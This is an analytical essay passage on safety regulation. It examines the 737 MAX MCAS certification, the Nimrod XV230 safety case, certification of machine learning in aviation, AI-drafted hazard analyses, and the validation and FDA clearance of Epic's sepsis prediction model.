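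On the flight from Denpasar, a spare pilot could watch the problem while the other two fought the controls, and his contextual judgement saved the aircraft. The next crew never learned what he had worked out. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft crew manual, so the pilots did not know that it existed. The Denpasar flight is therefore weak evidence for blaming the pilots, as some commentators did.

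### How the design passed

Aviation regulators grade possible failures by how much harm they could do. More severe grades require a lower probability of failure and more analysis. Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as "minor", which allowed a probability of one in 1,000. It classed a more serious MCAS failure as "hazardous", for which the limit was one in ten million.

To meet the stricter limit, Boeing counted the chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range, which it put at one in 1,000. If *p* is the probability of the system failure itself, the requirement becomes

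*p* × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷, so *p* ≤ 10⁻⁴.

The system could therefore fail a thousand times more often than the headline figure suggests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and that using it in this calculation was not standard practice. The multiplication also makes sense only if the failure is dangerous solely in those unusual conditions, but in both crashes MCAS activated during an ordinary climb.

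Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so classing a false MCAS activation as catastrophic would have ruled out reliance on one sensor. Boeing analysed only the worst combination of sensor faults, in which one sensor failed and the other gave false readings. It had already judged that combination catastrophic before adding MCAS, so it did not update the analysis afterwards, and nobody examined what a single false reading would do with MCAS installed. Boeing also did not revise the safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case.

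These classifications depended on the assumption that airline pilots would take four seconds to respond to a fault. The FAA's guidance was for test pilots to allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before responding, to imitate an ordinary crew, and Boeing used the total to predict how quickly airline pilots would act. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move 1.08 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. A full movement of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds.

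One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator. He called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or airlines, and that no rule required it to. A test pilot is probably quicker than most airline pilots, so the result should have prompted a proper study, even though a single simulator run does not show how long pilots take on average.

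The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA's four-second figure. The three-second part dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the fault. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also set off several other warnings at once, and Boeing's analysis did not adequately consider how these might distract the crew. Under the guidance, companies had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second, so Boeing could use the standard figure without defending it.

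### An old design and a delegated review

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. Under its Changed Product Rule, a company modifying an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, meet the applicable requirements. Some older requirements can continue to apply, and unaffected parts need no new assessment. This avoids re-examining thousands of parts with a long safety record. Boeing could therefore seek an amendment to the existing certificate for the MAX instead of a new one.

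The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule did not adequately cover cumulative effects, interactions between systems or *human factors*, meaning how people and equipment work together. For example, the angle-of-attack sensor fell outside the assessment because Boeing had not changed it and MCAS did not affect it, even though the sensor affected MCAS. The reviewers recommended also assessing "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensor.

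Although highly technical, the rule also left much to interpretation, which is Hart's problem of open texture. FAA officials disagreed about how to apply it, and nobody had clearly defined words such as "substantial" and "affect". The guidance on when a design needed a new certificate focused on large structural changes and left out changes to software or the crew's role.

One argument for keeping older requirements was that MAX pilots would already know the previous 737, and that differences between the models might confuse them. The concern was reasonable, but it did not apply to every airline or pilot. Air Canada bought the MAX without having bought earlier 737s, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

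The FAA also authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. Most aviation regulators delegate this way because manufacturers have more specialists, and the JATR did not think delegation was unsafe in itself. However, Boeing's authorised organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans but kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review. It later delegated more of the plans, and the review of the MCAS documents too.

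In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and false sensor data, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. His colleagues dismissed the concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them to the FAA. Boeing's procedures required employees in his position to try to resolve problems internally first, and the JATR found signs that some of these employees were working under undue pressure.

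In 2013, another authorised employee had agreed with a plan to avoid closer certification scrutiny and extra pilot training by describing MCAS as part of an older stabiliser function. This resembles the proxy compliance in Burnat and Davidson's model, where a provider has an incentive to limit what a regulator can see. The FAA would have learned little from counting completed approvals, because the person approving the description worked for the company that benefited from it.

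### Was the aircraft really compliant?

There is good reason to doubt that the certification met the regulations, although Boeing and the FAA both suggested that it had. Both had an obvious interest in saying that they had followed the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepted their claim and argued that two crashes of a "compliant airplane" proved that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed.

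The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not give the aircraft a clean bill of compliance. Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents, and the reviewers found it difficult to assess whether the company had fully demonstrated compliance. Among their specific doubts were the following:

- The certificate listed full compliance with a recent autopilot rule, but the autopilot did not disconnect when the stall warning activated. The reviewers could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance.
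- A rule on human factors appeared to apply to the whole aircraft, but Boeing applied it only in part and never assessed MCAS against it.
- Boeing stated that its development process met an industry safety standard, but the reviewers found numerous places where it did not.
- For a test of how the aircraft handled with the stabiliser out of position, Boeing assumed three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. At MCAS's speed, the figure would have been 0.81.

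The certified design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a defect kept it from working on most MAX aircraft. Boeing knew this and continued to deliver the planes.

Better compliance with the existing requirements would have reduced the risk, but the requirements themselves also needed to change. A proper human-factors assessment might well have exposed the danger. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design, and fuller disclosure would have made that involvement more likely. But Boeing could have updated its safety assessment and still used the four-second assumption, because it came from FAA guidance. No rule required Boeing to hand over the ten-second result either.

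The crashes are therefore stronger evidence about certificates than about compliance, because this certificate did not show that Boeing had complied fully. The JATR makes a better, more general argument, which would hold even if Boeing had behaved impeccably. As systems become more complex, rules cannot cover every scenario, so meeting all of them "does not necessarily ensure safety".

The case also offers limited support for relying on judgement instead. Boeing's engineers judged that MCAS was not new, because a military tanker already used a version of it, and that low speed was not the critical case. They knew the aircraft extremely well, but they did not know enough about an airline cockpit full of alarms and were not willing enough to listen to colleagues who saw a problem. The JATR pointed out that test pilots do not necessarily know how airline crews work.

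There is some evidence that compliance displaced thinking about safety. Some Boeing engineers told the reviewers that their work was to meet individual requirements, and they did not necessarily understand why the requirements existed. The reviewers also had the impression that teams used hazard assessments to document a finished design when they should have used them to shape it. But these are impressions from a troubled programme, and there was no comparison group. Boeing was also under intense pressure to compete with Airbus, which could have produced the same behaviour even without the rules.

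Certification still deserves some credit for the safety of air travel. The JATR reported a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one airline passenger death in the United States in more than ten years. It credited certification with a major role in this record, though most of its reviewers came from organisations that certify aircraft. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed. Even so, a regulator would need very strong evidence before replacing a system with that record.

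### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the operation and failure modes of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* shows that the agency issued its interim policy on some of these requirements in November 2023, nearly three years later.

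The Act also requires the FAA's own staff to review and validate human-factors assumptions, including those about pilots, before the agency delegates certain safety findings that rest on them to a manufacturer. This addresses the four-second problem better than writing a longer time into the rules would, because different faults take different times to recognise, and a new standard figure could go unquestioned just as the old one did. But the requirement will help only if the FAA has people able to challenge the manufacturer's evidence, and the JATR found very few human-factors specialists in the FAA's certification offices.

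In August 2024, the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, which standardises how manufacturers analyse failures across an airliner's systems. An advisory group had recommended such changes in 2001, and the JATR had urged the FAA to act faster. During such a delay, a manufacturer can comply with guidance that specialists already know is out of date.

There is now pressure to make certification faster. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, describe a bipartisan bill before the U.S. Congress aimed at new aircraft such as electric air taxis. The bill would have the FAA plan to use industry standards as much as possible, subject to the public interest in safety and the agency's discretion. That could free staff to work on harder questions, but it could also reduce the number of people who raise them.

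### Certifying machine learning

Engineers developing conventional aviation software trace written requirements to particular lines of code, then test the code. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so its numerical settings do not correspond to separate requirements. Engineers also normally check how much of a program their tests have exercised. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why this check can fail for a neural network: one input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can score 100% and show almost nothing. The FAA accepts, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

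The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance before it approves many applications. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to operations where the human user may be absent.

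EASA's approach centres on *learning assurance*: developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the system performs well enough on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must document how they chose and labelled their data, test the model on independent data and estimate how well it will perform on new cases. They must also check that the model still behaves as it did in training once it runs on the aircraft's more limited hardware.

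In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) advises them to consider data, explanations, human oversight and ethics together "rather than as separate checklists". It warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. Regulators should have asked this about MCAS. The question is useful because answering it properly requires evidence beyond the software, about crews, their training and the other alarms they may face.

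The FAA has started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the strategy in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* as working within existing rules where possible and beginning with low-risk uses. The FAA also distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and will consider only the fixed ones at first. The industry association AIA similarly wants regulators to start with lower-risk applications and add rules only where they find gaps.

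The first example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so an error should do little harm. That made the network a sensible first project, but we can learn little from it about how to certify a network that controls the aircraft.

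The two regulators also differ over what counts as good evidence. European and American standards bodies are writing a joint standard, and the FAA worries that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants companies to set and test requirements for the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA's priority seems right to me, since a careful process can still produce a bad model. But tests of the finished model depend on realistic cases, so regulators also need evidence about the data.

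Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the joint standard in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The first version will cover only the lower two of the four main levels of criticality. EASA is also excluding machine-learning components from the higher two levels for now, which keeps them out of functions where a failure could be catastrophic.

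Researchers are already studying how to certify those functions. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examined a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. They assigned it the highest criticality level and built a structured argument, similar to a safety case, around three properties. *Intent* means the specified behaviour is what users need. *Correctness* means the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm.

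The MAX shows why the first property matters. When it received a false sensor reading, the MCAS software largely did what Boeing had specified, so checking the software against its specification would not have revealed the danger. Paul and colleagues' method at least requires someone to defend the specification. The FAA funded the research but has not adopted the method as policy, and Paul and colleagues say it needs more work before it is practical across different levels of risk and autonomy.

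## The Nimrod safety case: a safety argument that became paperwork

Critics of rigid rules usually want regulators to ask instead for a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe. The British military used one for the Nimrod, an ageing reconnaissance aircraft. Engineers finished it in 2005, and the following year a Nimrod caught fire in the air because of a hazard that the safety case should have dealt with. AI companies have since adopted safety cases for their most capable models.

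### Claims, arguments and evidence

The writers of a safety case start with the broad claim that the system is safe enough, then break it into smaller claims until they can support each with evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the guidance for British military aircraft, has an example about aircrew, which in shortened form runs as follows:

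| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The aircrew are competent for their tasks | They are qualified, in practice and regularly assessed | The three claims below |
| They are qualified | They passed an approved course with competent instructors | Course approvals, instructors' certificates, course reports |
| They are in practice | Someone checks their recent flying against a set minimum before every flight | Logbooks, monthly logbook checks, the squadron's tracking records |
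| They are regularly assessed | Orders require periodic tests, and the squadron holds them | The orders and proof that the tests take place |

Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed much of the method, warned that a safety case needs both evidence to support its claims and an argument explaining how the evidence does so. Logbooks prove nothing until someone explains which claim they support. They also go out of date, so the example requires proof that supervisors check them every month. If the checks stopped, the claim would lose its support even though the logbooks still existed.

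Writing a safety argument requires contextual judgement. The Military Aviation Authority says that one expert in safety-case software will never build as robust an argument as a team that includes the people who fly and repair the aircraft.

### The fire on XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but investigators had photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment.

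The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary (available online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), he had no doubt that the fire was lit by a duct carrying very hot air through the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment in the lower fuselage. The fuel most likely overflowed from another tank during refuelling, escaped through a valve, ran back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped in through joints. The next most likely source was a leaking pipe coupling.

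The manufacturers had created the danger in three steps. In about 1969 they fitted the duct, in about 1979 they added an extra air-conditioning system that drew on it, and in about 1989 they installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the loss a "pure technical failure" to distinguish it from enemy action. The Military Aviation Authority says, more precisely, that it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft failed. The valve released excess fuel, as designed, and the duct was hot because it was in use. As with MCAS on the 737 MAX, testing each part against its specification would not have revealed the danger; someone had to ask what would happen when the fuel met the duct.

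### How the safety case missed it

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The job took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

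To argue that the risk of fire in the bay was acceptable, the writers had to show that fuel would rarely get in, that the duct would not ignite it, and that the crew could deal with a fire if one started. The Military Aviation Authority's account shows that all three parts of the argument were wrong:

| Part of the argument | According to the safety case | On the real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel rarely gets in | A coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |
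| Fuel rarely gets in | No assessment of overflow from the valve just ahead of the bay | Fuel had already come out of that valve during refuelling |
| The duct will not ignite it | The duct was in use only while the engines started | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| The duct will not ignite it | Insulation kept the surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some was in poor condition |
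| The crew can deal with a fire | The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |

The layers of protection in the Nimrod case were not independent. Writing about the aircraft without consulting the people who worked on it was enough to produce mistakes in every layer. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million times, but a shared cause makes joint failure more likely.

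Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected much of the table. But staff at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had no part in drawing up the safety case, and few knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. People on site knew that the duct was hot in flight, and anyone could have verified it, as with the hospital's late-arriving records.

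BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The process had identified the fire hazard from the duct, numbered H73, but left it with both labels. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems deliberately hid the scale of the unfinished work from its customer at handover meetings in 2004. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The project team later graded H73 "tolerable".

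Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People therefore saw the safety case as a way to document what they already knew.

Thirty years of flying is real evidence of safety, but much of it came from different operating conditions. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the RAF began using the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s, and the aircraft were getting old. The record also included an earlier Nimrod crew ditching their aircraft because of a fire they could not put out, and a hot-air duct rupturing on another Nimrod in November 2004.

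Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is credible, even allowing for hindsight, because the errors were so basic. For example, someone could have found out whether the bay had a fire suppression system by looking inside.

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case a "tick-box" exercise, and people often cite it as a warning against box-ticking. But he also found that the project team had not followed its own safety plan and that QinetiQ's sign-off broke the relevant regulations. A crude checklist might have helped. If the ministry had enforced a rule that nobody could sign while hazards remained unclassified, or without having read the reports, the handover would not have gone ahead.

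### "Paper safety" and the proposed cure

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote enormous reports, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process and paid less attention to whether the argument was sound. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* quotes his fear that people were treating the safety case as a paper "vault" in which they could deposit risks and forget about them.

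Lord Cullen, who had investigated the Piper Alpha disaster, heard similar complaints about civilian safety cases when he later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors focused on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave believed that safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence. The Nimrod evidence supports this claim that compliance displaces judgement only in part. The project team and QinetiQ did relax because they thought BAE Systems had finished the job. But people assumed the aircraft was safe because of its flying record, so they might have been just as complacent without a safety case. The Ministry of Defence was also trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave blamed the resulting upheaval for distracting people from safety.

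His best-known remedy was to rename safety cases "risk cases", to remind their writers that the job was to manage risk and not to assume safety. The name matters because someone asked to describe an aircraft's risks has to look for them, and can't stop after finding enough support for the claim that it is safe. He also wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. He wanted the military to write them itself, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft.

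After the review, the government created the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's equipment organisation, counts this among the review's most significant results. But the authority still uses the term "safety case" and defines it as a case that the aircraft is safe. It also departed from the review's recommendation that the regulator should own each case. Instead, a named person in the military command is responsible for the case of an aircraft in service, so that the same body doesn't both write and approve the argument. This seems wiser than that proposal, since a regulator would find it hard to criticise its own work.

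The authority's audits suggest that the old habits persisted. The authority found that safety cases were too often just collections of evidence, with nothing linking the documents to the claim.

### Do safety cases work?

Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is much more sceptical. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Hobbs reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

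Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that a required process avoids the problem because the people following it do not get to choose what information to give the regulator. That helps, but it doesn't remove bias. Boeing followed a set procedure for grading hazards and still chose convenient assumptions, and surgical staff recorded introductions that never happened.

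Her other objection, from a second post (2014), is harder to answer. She worried that regulators were setting goals before engineers had the techniques to tell whether a system met them, and said that reviewing the argument could not make up for inadequate analysis. Her worry applies especially to neural networks, for which the usual measures of test coverage can be nearly meaningless.

Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, replied to Leveson in a review also titled *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He had helped to develop Britain's safety-case rules for offshore oil and gas and was the principal architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he had both expertise and a stake in the answer. He objected most strongly to her statement that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". He wrote that she gave no source for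 this and that North Sea data did not support it.

Wilkinson is right that an accusation like that needs a source. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect, so they cannot show what changed when companies started writing safety cases. He acknowledges that major disasters are too rare to reveal much and that ordinary injury figures do not track the risk of disaster. The offshore record therefore doesn't settle the dispute.

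He is more convincing on where each method fits. Leveson had compared safety cases with the more prescriptive regime for American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson points out that one organisation runs those submarines and has only a few classes of them, whereas many companies run offshore installations that differ greatly in design and risk. Detailed rules are easier to write for a uniform fleet. AI systems in hospitals, cars and welfare offices are more like the offshore installations.

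Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, and thinks the answer is a skilled regulator who challenges the argument. Some engineers also want someone to write the opposing case, that the system is *unsafe*. Either approach would have helped with the Nimrod, where the independent adviser asked no intelligent questions at the handover.

The evidence that safety cases improve safety is thin. Wilkinson relies on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had helped companies identify and control hazards better. Some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. But the review was about perceived benefits, and views were mixed on whether safety culture had improved.

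Even researchers at the University of York, which has done more than almost anywhere else to develop safety cases, call the evidence for the method poor. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little research on whether companies would do more good by spending the money on other safety work. The main study they found relied on earlier literature and interviews. They add that few safety activities have better evidence behind them, and that the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. A proper experiment would be extremely expensive, because no company wants to assure the same system twice.

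*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews practice in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Experts in each industry summarised the literature, but the project did not measure accident rates. The researchers found that inexperience could lead companies to write overcomplicated safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulator, and that regulators needed training too. They advised healthcare organisations to use safety cases to set out their risks, rather than to prove to regulators that their services were acceptably safe. They feared that organisations with weak safety management would treat a new regulatory requirement as one more document to produce.

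That advice is sensible, but regulators still have to decide whether to allow a system. If they lack staff who can reject a bad safety case, a simpler rule that an inspector can check may protect people better.

### When AI writes the first draft

Engineers are now using language models to draft hazard analyses, which identify what could go wrong and form the basis of a safety case. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper with no experiments, Siddique (2026) argues that this can make the analysis worse even when the draft looks good. In Siddique's account, engineers who start from an AI's list tend to think within its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries and doubt any hazard it left out. Siddique adds that managers who see how quickly the draft appeared give engineers less time.

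Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and an AI 65%. If the AI goes first, the three effects on the engineer's thinking multiply the chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. Time pressure multiplies it by another 0.6:

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086.

The engineer therefore finds about 9% of what the AI missed, and together they find 65% + (35% × 0.086), or 68%. This is well below what the engineer would find alone. If the engineer goes first and the AI then suggests additions, Siddique's formula gives 90%.

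These multipliers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven, because Siddique says time pressure applies when the engineer goes first but leaves it out of that calculation. Including the same 0.6 multiplier lowers the engineer's own share from 85% to 51% and the total to about 67%, slightly worse than when the AI goes first. Without time pressure in either case, the total is 90% with the engineer first and 70% with the AI first. On these assumptions, having the engineer go first helps only if managers also protect the engineer's time.

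The result also depends on how good the AI is. Siddique calculates that an AI-first analysis would match the unaided engineer once the AI could find 74% of the hazards, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%. Some of the research the paper cites tested models as old as ChatGPT-4, so a current model might come closer to that threshold than the 65% the paper assumes.

The model also measures only the share of hazards found. On the Nimrod, BAE Systems had listed the duct hazard, but nobody resolved it. Siddique considers another arrangement in which engineers do all the analysis and the AI handles only supporting tasks such as formatting and cross-referencing. This scores 84% in the model, almost the same as the engineer alone. Even in that role, software could have shown the people at the 2004 handover that 40% of the hazards were still open.

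## Medical AI: regulatory clearance and testing in the hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool adopted by hundreds of American hospitals, reached patients without a formal approval process, unlike the 737 MAX and the Nimrod, which each went through one before they failed. Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released the model in 2018 without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines and medical devices. Hospitals therefore had to find out for themselves whether it worked.

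Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Epic's model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis developed in 2,552 (7%) of their 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, identifying only 843. Staff would have had about eight flagged patients for each true case.

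The researchers also measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, with the standard metric, the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model got 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

Many of the correct alerts were also of little use because staff were already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. It flagged about 38 hospital stays for every patient whom an alert might have helped.

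In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's calculations but objected that they defined sepsis by billing codes. Those codes record what a hospital charged for and don't reliably show when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because the doctor had noticed the problem.

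The model was a fairly simple statistical formula, of the kind that did so well in Meehl's research. But it did badly on two of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using a formula: having the right variables and a reliable measure of the outcome.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, which is good. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports poor results from two county emergency departments.

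### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by clinical criteria instead of billing codes. Each hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, using the scores it produced during normal care. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version's was 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. In the cases the new version caught, its score typically crossed the threshold one to seven hours before staff first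 ordered antibiotics or relevant tests.

This is an improvement, though the study's design may overstate the model's performance. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore appear correct because of the treatment it triggered, while a patient whose sepsis everybody missed would not be counted. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the new version was introduced, which suggests that alerts added few cases in this way. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

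### What FDA clearance establishes

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one the FDA has already cleared, and normally needs no clinical data to do so (Healthcare Brew, 2025). This resembles the amended certificate for the 737 MAX, except that the earlier device may itself have had little testing.

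Some software needs no clearance at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on guidance it issued in January 2026:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, some test results and clinical guidelines.
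- It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not issue a specific diagnosis or instruction.
- The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The last criterion makes a doctor's judgement a legal substitute for clearance. The FDA recognises that this substitute is weaker in an emergency, because people are more prone to automation bias when they have no time to consider other information. It therefore counts software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a medical device, and Epic's model fits that description. For less urgent tools, makers can help to satisfy the criterion by supplying a plain account of the algorithm, its data and its test results, though a busy doctor may never read it.

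The 2026 guidance also relaxes the third criterion. If only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements. For example, it would not enforce them for a tool that predicts future heart attacks from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood test results, but the same tool would need oversight if it predicted heart attacks in the next 24 hours.

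Clearance might have caught the design faults in the first version of Epic's sepsis model, but it would probably have missed the variation between hospitals. A careful reviewer could have spotted the antibiotic orders and the billing codes, since both were visible on paper. However, Epic's results looked respectable by its own definition of sepsis, and the 510(k) route would not have required a prospective test at an outside hospital.

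Regulators also have to deal with models that change after clearance. According to TechTarget, the FDA finalised non-binding guidance at the end of 2024 that was meant to simplify approval for AI devices. Under this guidance, the maker can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application, describing which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

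Such a plan would suit Epic's second version, because each hospital that retrains it ends up with a slightly different model, and no single test result covers them all. However, the plan governs only changes to the software. A hospital's patients can also change, and others may notice this before the maker does.

### Recalls of cleared devices

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 of them against the agency's recall records. Companies had issued 182 recalls covering 60 of the devices (6.3%), and 109 of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

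Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. That fits the idea that the FDA clears some devices on too little evidence, but a later study makes the link look less certain. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices. Companies recalled 43 of them. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference.
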